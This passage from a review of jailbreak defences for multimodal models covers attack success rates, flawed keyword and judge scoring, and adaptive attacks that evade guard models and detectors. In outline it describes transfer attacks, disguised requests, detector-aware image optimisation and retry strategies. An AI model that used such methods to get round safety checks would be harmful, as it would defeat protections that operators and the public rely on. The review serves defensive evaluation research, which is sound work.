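An operator can also lower the attack success rate (ASR) by choosing a different target model. Jia and colleagues ran the four attack sets on several commercial models with no added defence. The table gives the ASRs in per cent.

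| Model | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.0 | 9.7 | 56.6 | 12.9 | 25.5 |
| GPT-5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.0 | 15.8 | 50.7 | 30.6 | 32.3 |

On average, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4 lowered ASR more than adding any of the 13 defences to GPT-4o, except QGuard and MLLM-Protector. A newer model does not always have a lower ASR, however, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than GPT-4o on three of the four sets.

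A model can resist more attacks without refusing more harmless requests. On ComicJailbreak, at least one version of the attack succeeded for 39% of harmful requests on GPT-5.1 and 90.5% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. When Tan and colleagues gave the models harmless requests on sensitive topics as plain text, GPT-5.1 also refused fewer of them, 9% compared with 18% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

On *MTMCS-Bench*, GPT-5.2 scored 3.40 for safety and 3.82 for helpfulness in escalation conversations, and 4.50 and 4.15 in context-switch conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 was safer on escalation, at 4.32, but its helpfulness fell to 2.75 on context switches. With the AdaShield-A defence prompt, the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B slightly exceeded GPT-5.2's safety score on escalation, but it was less safe on context switches and less helpful on both. The prompt therefore closed only part of the gap between Qwen3-VL-8B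 and the much stronger GPT-5.2.

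## Do the reported scores measure safety?

Attack success rates and refusal rates depend on how a program labels each answer. Keyword scoring needs the least computation, but it is less reliable when the defence is a prompt. The prompt tells the model to consider whether a request is harmful, or to say "I am sorry", so the model often writes the words that the scoring counts as a refusal.

Keyword scoring can mistake an answer for a refusal. Suppose a hardware shop's customer asks how long to leave drain cleaner in a pipe, and the defended assistant replies that the request isn't harmful or unethical, then says to wait fifteen minutes. A keyword list that includes "harmful" would record a refusal. The model might write the same kind of preamble before complying with a dangerous request, and the scoring would credit the defence with stopping an attack. Keyword scoring can therefore overstate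 both a defence's caution on harmless requests and its effectiveness on harmful ones.

### An audit of 28,000 harmless answers

Nutfullin and colleagues found this fault in their own earlier work, which had suggested that defended models refused many harmless requests. They had tested eight open models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL families in seven set-ups, including no defence, several safety prompts, and a vote over five noisy copies of the image. Each model answered 500 harmless questions about images in each set-up, for a total of 28,000 answers.

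One of the prompts, modelled on RapGuard, told the model to reason step by step about the request's safety before answering, starting with whether the text asked for harmful, illegal or unethical content. The keyword list included "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical" as single words.

Keywords flagged 7,532 of the 28,000 answers as refusals, or 27%. For the audit, an LLM judge from the Haiku family labelled answers as refusals, real answers or garbage. It read almost all the flagged answers but only a tenth of the others, so Nutfullin and colleagues had to estimate the total. In outline:

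estimated refusals = refusals among flagged answers + refusal rate in the sample × number of unflagged answers

The estimate was about 138 refusals, or 0.52% of the usable answers. Keyword matching had flagged about 55 times as many. Nutfullin and colleagues withdrew their earlier conclusion.

The judge classed 7,376 of the flagged answers as real answers, and 90% of these came from set-ups with the reason-aloud prompt. Nearly all of that 90% repeated the prompt's wording, typically by stating that the request was not harmful and then answering it. Other false alarms included a model that wrote "I cannot determine" to admit that it couldn't tell, and one that wrote "I can't believe" when quoting a possible answer to the question.

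Three of the seven set-ups appear to include the reason-aloud prompt. If so, keyword matching wrongly flagged about 55% of the answers in those three and 5% in the other four. An error that varies this much between set-ups doesn't cancel out when researchers compare a defended model with an undefended one.

The same problem may have inflated the safety scores on attacks. Combining the reason-aloud prompt with a static safety prompt raised the keyword score in 27 of 32 pairings of model and test set. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, went from 88% to 100% on FigStep. The prompts may have made the models safer or only made them write more words from the list. The original answers no longer exist, so nobody can check which.

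A smaller check on harmful requests found errors in both directions. The keyword rule, which also had a list of phrases that suggest compliance, labelled 72 of 246 answers to attacks as harmful. The judge labelled 43 as harmful, including 30 of the same answers. The keyword rule missed 13 answers that the judge labelled harmful and flagged 42 that the judge did not. These answers were not a random sample, so the error rates don't apply to the whole archive.

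### Attacks that never reached the model

Nutfullin and colleagues also checked whether each test had delivered the attack it was supposed to deliver. They excluded three of their seven test sets:

- For MM-SafetyBench, their software had drawn the reworded question in the image instead of the key phrase that carries the harmful content.
- For the part of JailBreakV with images, only 360 of the 2,000 cases had an image, and the software could send the rest as text without reporting an error.
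- For a set of optimised image patches, the software had drawn text and a random rectangle.

Testing a model with a random rectangle doesn't show whether it would resist an optimised patch, and relabelling its answers can't fix that. The exclusions removed 4,180 of the 9,000 inputs. Of the remaining 4,820, only the 500 FigStep cases contained images, so the safety results provide little evidence about multimodal attacks in general.

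Some of the near-perfect safety scores for three of the Qwen models may also come from empty answers. A formatting error had made these models return nothing to harmless questions. Nutfullin and colleagues repaired those runs, but the attack tests had used the same faulty format, and the keyword rule counted an empty answer as safe.

### How far to trust the audit

The audit relied on one judge, which was given only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and not the question. When it labelled 580 answers twice, its two verdicts on whether the answer was a refusal matched 95% of the time. But a high match rate was easy to reach because most answers clearly weren't refusals, and agreement on the refusals was only 18%.

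Rates for individual models are therefore unreliable. The highest, 3.24% for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO with the static prompt, could be as low as 0.4% depending on how the researchers settled conflicting labels. The main finding is much more reliable. The keyword results could be roughly right only if the judge had mistaken thousands of refusals for answers, and the repeated labels show no sign of errors on that scale.

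The defences were also simplified. The RapGuard version left out the draft, the self-check and the second attempt, and the static prompt only resembled AdaShield-S. The harmless questions came from MMBench, an ordinary test of image understanding, so a refusal rate of 0.52% doesn't conflict with the much higher rates other researchers found for requests that look dangerous. But the low rate does mean that researchers who find any high over-refusal rate for a safety prompt need to check that the responses they counted as refusals really were refusals.

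### AdaShield's keyword list

AdaShield's published scores count a response as a refusal if it contains any of more than 40 phrases. Many are typical of refusals, but the list in Wang and colleagues' appendix also includes "avoid", "regret", "Hello!" and "It's important to note". A guide to committing fraud would therefore count as a refusal if it explained how to "avoid" suspicion.

The table gives LLaVA-1.5-13B's attack success rates, in per cent, by keywords and by the GPT judge that rechecked the answers.

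| Defence | QR, keywords | QR, GPT judge | FigStep, keywords | FigStep, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.75 | 67.71 | 70.47 | 87.21 |
| AdaShield-S | 24.43 | 20.61 | 26.05 | 35.58 |
| AdaShield-A | 15.22 | 15.43 | 10.47 | 22.33 |

On FigStep, keyword matching missed many harmful answers even without a defence. The undefended model had no safety prompt to repeat, so the extra 17 points must come from harmful answers that happen to contain listed phrases. FigStep asks for long lists of detailed items, which makes answers more likely to contain words such as "avoid".

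AdaShield-A lowered ASR on FigStep by a similar amount under both scoring methods, 60 points with keywords and 65 with the judge. But an operator deciding whether the defence is good enough also needs to know how many attacks still succeed, and that number depends heavily on the scoring method.

The GPT judge is also flawed. Its instructions define "safe" as strictly following the rules for the topic and "unsafe" as directly and fully breaking them, which leaves no label for an answer that partly breaks them. The printed procedure gives the judge the answer and the topic's rules but not the question.

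Those rules may even reward the same phrase as the keywords do. Some of AdaShield-A's refined prompts cite a safety rule that a safe reply to a legal question must start with "I am sorry". If the judge received the same rule, it may have marked a polite, harmless answer as unsafe because it lacked an apology.

The keyword check used to refine those prompts has the same weakness, because a prompt would pass even if the model apologised and then gave a harmful answer.

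### Judges that disagree with keywords, and with one another

Guo and colleagues measured how well keyword scoring agreed with Llama Guard, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters when most answers get the same label. If two methods each randomly label 90% of answers as safe, they will agree 82% of the time, and kappa will be zero. Kappa was mostly close to zero or negative across the models and attack sets that Guo and colleagues compared.

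Llama Guard's list of hazards leaves out some of the topics in these test sets, so keywords are not the only cause of that disagreement.

Yin and colleagues found a large gap in the opposite direction to the one in the 28,000-answer audit. In their main test of steering, refusals rose by an average of 41 percentage points when identified by keywords at the very start of the answer, but by only 8 points when Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers. The two methods gave the same label only 43% of the time.

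Most of the difference comes from the undefended models. Measured by keywords, they refused 11% to 32% of attacks. The judge's scores ranged from 81% to 95%, because they also counted evasive answers and refusals that the keywords missed, which left little room for improvement. If the middle of each range is used as a rough starting point, steering removed about half of the failures measured by keywords and about two-thirds of those measured by the judge. The defence looks useful on either measure, but the undefended models look mostly unsafe by keywords and mostly safe by the judge.

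Yin and colleagues' main claim also holds up. By the judge's count, steering raised refusals in 14 of 15 combinations of model and layer, while a random change of the same size had no effect on average. But a small judge that finds refusals nearly everywhere could overcount them, and deciding between the two methods would require human labels for the same answers.

Stronger judges also disagree about how often attacks succeed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) had four judges score the same stored answers to disguised harmful requests. Attacks succeeded less often with the defence according to all four judges, but the attack success rates differed between judges by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed mainly about answers that outlined a harmful program without supplying the working content.

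Even a single judge can be inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same 100 answers in two runs, but the judge's verdict changed on between three and seven of them. A difference of a few points between two defences may therefore come only from the judge's inconsistency.

### Who issued the refusal?

A perfect judge could still credit the wrong part of the system. When an operator puts a guard model in front of a target model, either of them can refuse, and a single refusal rate adds the two together. Separating them is easy for anyone running the test. The guard sends a fixed sentence in place of the target model's answer, so an exact match for that sentence identifies the guard's refusals, and a judge can count the target model's among the rest:

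guard's share = guard's refusals / (guard's refusals + target model's refusals)

Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for WildGuard, a text-only guard model, placed in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They used 100 harmful requests in each test and varied what the guard could read. All figures in the table except the share are per 100 requests.

| What the guard read | Guard's refusals | Target model's refusals | Guard's share | Successful attacks, no guard | Successful attacks, with guard |
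|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless stock sentence, with the request in the image | 0 | 36–91 | 0% | 8–60 | 7–59 |
| A disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 39–60 | 25–48 |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 39–60 | 1 |

The 0% case is the simplest form of structure-based attack. WildGuard refused all 100 requests when they arrived as typed text and none when the same words arrived as an image. It also flagged none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, because it doesn't receive the image. With InternVL3-8B as the target model, the system still refused 91 of the 100 harmful requests, but all 91 refusals came from the target model. With GuardReasoner-VL, which reads images, as the guard, the system refused all 100, and the guard issued 99 of those refusals. The two systems' refusal rates look similar even though WildGuard blocked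 none of the image requests.

The difference became obvious on Pixtral-12B, a weaker target model, where attacks through the image succeeded 59% of the time with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. But GuardReasoner-VL also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests sent as images, and 81 of 100 harmless requests that researchers had selected because models tend to refuse them.

In the 41–45% case, the attacker rewrote the request as a programming or logic exercise and sent it as text. WildGuard caught fewer than a third of these requests, which is fewer than the target models refused.

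In the 99% case, WildGuard received the original benchmark request without the disguise, while the target model received the disguised version. This can't happen in a working system, because no operator has access to the original request. The guard blocked almost everything, and a reader who saw only the final success rate of 1% would conclude that it was very good at recognising disguised requests.

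### Refusals issued and harm prevented

An operator can't tell from the guard's share how many harmful answers the guard prevented, because the target model might have refused the same requests itself. The operator also needs the result without the guard. WildGuard blocked all 100 plainly typed requests on both target models, a share of 100% each time. Without it, InternVL3-8B would have answered about 5 of them harmfully and Pixtral-12B about 45.

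With disguised requests, WildGuard's 28 to 30 refusals lowered the number of successful attacks by 9 to 20. So roughly a third to two-thirds of its refusals stopped a harmful answer, and the rest replaced answers that were already refusals or otherwise harmless.

A response can also contain a refusal and still be harmful. Zhang and colleagues sorted responses into five groups: blocked by the guard, refused by the model, harmful, both refused and harmful, or neither. In one test, Pixtral-12B refused and then partly complied in 14 of 100 responses. Keyword scoring would probably count most of those as successes for the defence.

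### The wrong text in a defence's internal steps

Giving a defence the undisguised request also inflated results for ECSO, which checks the model's draft and, if necessary, answers again from a caption of the image. ECSO does nothing without an image, so Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated one to disguised text requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO lowered the attack success rate from 68% to 5% when its later steps used the undisguised request. When those steps used the disguised text the attacker sent, the rate fell by 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

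On InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, ECSO appeared to lower attack success by 8 to 38 points with the original request. With the attacker's text, the changes ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none was statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the final step, where the model writes a new answer. They had expected it to come from the step that judges whether the draft is harmful, but that step made almost no difference when they gave the original request to one step at a time. The test had replaced the disguised attack with an easier one, an openly harmful question that the model could already refuse.

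The mistake is easy to make with ECSO's published code, which fills every step from a single text field and can't distinguish the attacker's wording from the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues found similar risks in the code of several other projects, but no other published result that this problem had inflated. The mistake can't arise when the benchmark's request and the attacker's text are the same.

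### What a sound static test records

Nutfullin and colleagues propose that researchers keep four kinds of record:

- the exact image and text that reached the model, with a digital fingerprint that ties each input to the intended test case
- the exact versions of the model, prompt, defence and software
- the answer that the user would see, stored separately from votes, blank outputs and errors
- the version of the scoring method, with evidence that its labels match an independent reading of the answers

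The order matters because better scoring can't fix a test that sent the wrong image, and nobody can rescore answers that weren't kept. The researchers' own archive falls short of this standard because they didn't keep the answers from their four remaining attack tests. They kept the answers to harmless questions but hadn't validated the judge.

Validating a scoring method requires people to label some of the answers. If the true refusal rate is around 0.5%, a purely random sample would contain only about one refusal in every 200 answers. It is more efficient to check many of the answers that keywords flag or that two judges label differently, along with a random sample of the rest, and then weight the results as the audit did. Each defence should be checked separately, since a scoring method that works on undefended answers may fail on answers that begin with a safety preamble.

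For a system with several parts, the records also need to include the input to each part and which part produced each refusal. Evaluators should test the undefended model on the same attacks in the same form, because if it already refuses them, a guard that adds nothing can still appear to score very well. They should also run harmless requests through the same pipeline, including some in the attack's format and some on alarming subjects.

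Results from small tests also need a margin of error. With 100 attacks and a success rate of 25%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. Running every defence on the same requests makes comparisons more precise, because researchers can count the requests on which the outcome changed. Publishing the answers, or sharing them privately where they are dangerous, would let others apply a different judge without rerunning the models.

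## Do the defences hold up against an attacker who adapts to them?

Even a carefully scored static test measures a defence only against attacks written without knowledge of that defence. An adaptive attacker can study the defence and design an attack around it, or just read each refusal, change the request and try again.

### What the attacker knows

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access to a model:

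- With the weights, an attacker can read the model's internal states and calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output.
- With the scores, an attacker can send any input and see the probabilities of the possible outputs, which reveal whether a failed attempt came close.
- With answers only, an attacker sees the text that comes back and nothing else.

An attacker may have more access to some parts of a system than to others. The hardware shop's customers see only the assistant's answers, but if the shop screens requests with Llama Guard 4, an attacker can download the same guard and test attacks on it privately.

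An attacker who can see only a closed model's answers can still prepare images on an open model and send them to the closed one. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the defence that inserts harmless demonstrations, attacked an undefended GPT-5.4 this way, using images altered with MiniGPT-4, a much older open model. As the permitted pixel change grew eightfold, ASR rose from 40% to 54%. The attacks also included harmful demonstrations, so the altered images account for only part of that success.

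Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's work on ciphers in 1883. The assumption is reasonable here because many services use the same published defences, system prompts can leak, and anyone can learn about a filter by watching what it refuses. If a defence depends on secrecy, it can fail everywhere at once when the secret gets out, and operators may not notice.

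Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it delays an attack. They criticise the common practices of testing defences with a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or with a general-purpose attack program that is given little computing power and not adapted to the defence. Similarly, researchers regularly broke image-classifier defences published at leading conferences by using variants of simple, known attacks.

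### Why some designs are easier to get around

The target model receives the defence prompt and the attack in a single sequence of vectors. Training may teach the model to give the operator's instructions more weight, but nothing in the architecture forces it to follow them. The attacker still only needs to get a harmful answer, and can search for an input that produces one with the defence prompt in place.

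A separate detector gives the attacker two conditions to meet at once:

chance of success = chance of passing the detector × chance of a harmful answer among inputs that pass

These aims can conflict, because a request vague enough to pass the detector may be too vague for the target model to follow. But they conflict only if the detector responds to something the attack needs. If it responds to a stock sentence, the attacker can reword that sentence without weakening the attack.

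Adding a second detector helps only to the extent that the two miss different attacks. Suppose each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But if the second detector misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, 6% get past both.

An adaptive attacker looks for weaknesses that the detectors share, so the detectors are less likely to fail independently. AdaShield-A's retrieval step, JailDAM, SelfGuard and the detector that Zhang and colleagues built for their demonstrations all use CLIP encoders, so an image altered to mislead one of them might mislead the others too. A draft check that reads only the answer would probably share fewer weaknesses with them, because it never receives the image.

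### What repeated tries do

A low success rate per try can still mean near-certain success for a patient attacker. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent,

chance of at least one success in 100 tries = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%

The odds are already slightly better than even after 35 tries.

Real tries aren't fully independent. An average ASR of 2% could come from a few requests that always succeed and many that never do, and then repeating a failed request gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can make later tries more likely to work. A single ASR is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, unless researchers also report how it grows with the number of tries.

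### A detector-aware test with images

The most direct evidence for multimodal models comes from a test that Zhang and colleagues ran on their own defence in September 2026. The attacker altered each input to lower the risk score that triggers demonstrations or a refusal, while keeping the jailbreak effective.

On Qwen3-VL-8B, ASR was 25.61% when the attacker made no changes aimed at the detector. It rose to 32.20%, 38.21%, 43.71% and 46.80% as the limit on image changes increased to 2, 4, 8 and 16 units. More than half of this rise had occurred by the 4-unit limit. With a hardened detector, ASR was 40.79% at the 16-unit limit.

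The table gives the ASRs, in per cent, for image attacks on all five models. The last two columns show how much of the defence's original reduction in ASR remained against the detector-aware attack.

| Target model | No defence | Defence, ordinary attack | Defence, detector-aware attack | Hardened detector, detector-aware attack | Reduction left | Reduction left, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
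| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.61 | 33.85 | 61.68 | 53.84 | 18% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.92 | 31.57 | 59.11 | 51.49 | 15% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.65 | 25.61 | 46.80 | 40.79 | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.87 | 24.40 | 46.40 | 39.81 | 20% | 44% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 51.32 | 24.45 | 47.29 | 40.47 | 15% | 40% |

The defence held up best on Qwen3-VL-8B. On the other four models, the attacker undid 80% to 85% of the original reduction. Text attacks and combined text-and-image attacks followed the same pattern.

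The undefended rates come from the main test, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the undefended models with the adapted inputs. Those inputs may be weaker jailbreaks because they were optimised for two aims. If so, their undefended rate would be lower, and the defence would contribute even less than the table suggests.

Many of the altered inputs probably avoided both the demonstrations and the refusals. In an earlier test on Qwen3-VL-8B, demonstrations alone held ASR to 35%. The detector-aware attack reached 47%, which suggests that the detector often let requests through unchanged.

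Zhang and colleagues describe the decline in protection as graceful. The attack success rate does rise gradually, but the attacker adapted only to the detector, not to the fixed set of demonstrations. They also don't report how often the hardened detector flagged harmless requests, so it may have stopped more attacks partly by flagging more requests of every kind. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain a challenge.

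### Detectors that read internal states

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, ran a harsher test on text-only models. They tailored an attack to each of five detectors, including their own, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). The attacker had the target model's weights and full knowledge of the detector. At each layer of the target model, MTK ranks stored harmless and harmful requests by how close they are to the new request. It flags the new request if this ranking changes in unusual ways from layer to layer.

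The table gives the results in per cent. An attack succeeds undetected if it gets a harmful answer and the detector misses it.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks detected, Llama 2 | Adapted attacks detected, Llama 2 | Undetected success, Llama 2 | Undetected success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83 | 4 | 78 | 90 |
| SaP | 73 | 0 | 62 | 92 |
| HSF | 38 | 28 | 48 | 90 |
| GradSafe | 71 | 12 | 50 | 81 |
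| MTK | 95 | 76 | 17 | 13 |

The four older detectors let through an average of 60% of adapted attacks on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna. On Vicuna they detected none, although the attacks still produced harmful answers between 81% and 92% of the time. Evading these detectors therefore barely conflicted with producing harmful answers. HiddenDetect's result also matters for multimodal models, because operators can use the detector to screen requests with images.

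MTK did much better, but 17% of attacks still succeeded undetected, which is high if an attacker can retry. At that rate, five independent tries would have a 61% chance of at least one success. The tests also allowed the detectors a false positive rate of about 5%. At 1%, MTK missed 26% of even ordinary attacks.

The undetected rates are themselves approximate. Zhang and colleagues calculate them as

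undetected success = ASR × (1 − detection rate)

If the detection rate covers failed attacks as well as successful ones, this formula is exact only when MTK detects both equally often. If MTK detects them at different rates, the true figure for Llama 2 could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

They tried three versions of the attack on MTK, each with nine settings for how strongly it favoured evasion. In one version, ASR soon fell from 75% to zero as this setting increased. In another, ASR fell only from 72% to 57% across the whole range. The conflict between the attacker's aims therefore depends partly on the design of the attack, and a better design might reduce it further.

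All three versions used a search that follows small improvements in a score. MTK's rankings change in jumps, so the researchers had to use a substitute score. Nasr and colleagues consider such searches unreliable for text and generally recommend attacks that change the wording directly, including attacks written by people. These attacks don't need a smooth score, but the adaptive tests of MTK didn't include any.

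Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on images only with fixed attack sets, including MM-SafetyBench and JailBreakV-28K. The results against adaptive attacks may not hold for images, because an attacker can adjust pixels more finely than words. The researchers acknowledge that a future attack might keep a harmful request close to harmless ones in every layer.

### Strong attacks that may not be adaptive

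Jing and colleagues tested SelfGuard on images optimised to jailbreak multimodal models, and its AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every size of pixel change they tested. This attack wasn't adaptive, because the images were optimised only against the multimodal models and not to lower their SelfGuard scores. Jing and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks, which would optimise image and text together against the detector, to future work.

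In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) test CARE, a steering defence that removes patterns typical of harmful requests from the target model's internal states. Against two powerful image-optimisation attacks, the attack success rate was 3–15% with CARE and 56–89% without it. Fu and colleagues conclude that even these stronger attacks could not seriously weaken the defence, but they don't state that the attacks were adapted to CARE.

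Their figures suggest otherwise. In all eight comparisons, the attack with no limit on pixel changes had the lowest success rate against CARE. Without the defence, that attack always succeeded more often than the most tightly limited one. An attacker who can change pixels freely can still choose a small change, so an attack properly optimised against CARE should do at least as well without a limit. The larger changes may have worked better on the undefended model but been easier for CARE to remove.

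### Tests by outside attackers

Researchers have little incentive to break their own defence, so tests by others are especially useful. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for text-only models and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, including 96% to 98% against an optimised defence prompt. In tests on multimodal models, a trained attacker remained effective when AdaShield or guard models protected the target.

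Attackers can also make guard models flag harmless input. They could use these false alarms to block other people's requests, for instance by planting text or an image in a document that an assistant will read. The damage could last longer with a defence such as TIM, because it trains the target model to refuse whatever its detector flags.

### Raising the cost of an attack

A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having, because many people who try a jailbreak probably copy one they found and give up if it fails. Static tests are a reasonable guide to how well a defence stops these people.

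A defence can also make an attack require more computation. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known text attack needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to produce a single short attack. An operator could easily notice that many queries from one account. But an attacker with a copy of the target model and its defence can run the queries privately and send only the finished attack.

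Limiting retries reduces the attacker's chance of success. With a 2% chance per try, ten tries give an 18% chance of success, about the same as 100 tries at 0.2%. Cutting the number of tries to a tenth therefore helps about as much as cutting the success rate per try to a tenth, provided the attacker can't get around the limit by opening more accounts.

Account monitoring can help too, because a detector leaves a record of failed tries. Suppose 90% of an attacker's tries trigger the detector, 2% get a harmful answer unnoticed and the rest do neither. If the operator suspends the account at the third alarm,

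chance of a success before suspension = 1 − (0.90 / 0.92)³ = 6%

The same rule would be unfair to regular customers. With a false positive rate of 2%, a customer would trigger a third false alarm after 150 requests on average. An operator could count only alarms within a short period, or have a person review the account first. In the MTK paper, Zhang and colleagues also recommend human review over silent blocking.

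The value of these defences depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. For a hardware shop, stopping casual misuse may be enough. When the attacker wants instructions that would help someone build a weapon, even one success may be unacceptable, because the attacker can share the answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

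### What a convincing adaptive test would include

The main test should give the attacker full knowledge of the system, including the defence prompt, every detector and every threshold. Researchers can then repeat it with an attacker who sees only the system's answers, to measure how much protection secrecy adds. Both should attack the complete system, because an input that gets past each part separately may not get past them all together.

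A test of a multimodal model should let the attacker change the image and the text together. It should also combine several attack methods with attempts by skilled people, and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. Average success rates understate the risk because an attacker could try several settings on the same request. Across the 27 attack settings for MTK, undetected success averaged 7% but reached 19% in the setting most favourable to the attacker.

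Researchers must also show that their attack is strong. They should run it on the undefended model with the same budget, and check that more tries or larger permitted changes never lower its success rate. If they then harden the defence, they should let the attacker try again against the new version.

The detector's thresholds should be the same for attacks and harmless requests, or it could appear to resist adaptive attacks by refusing more harmless requests. People should read the answers counted as successes, as Nasr and colleagues did to check that their attacks hadn't merely exploited the scoring. Evaluators should also report how much time and computing the attackers used, because a low ASR after an hour of effort is much weaker evidence than the same rate after a month.
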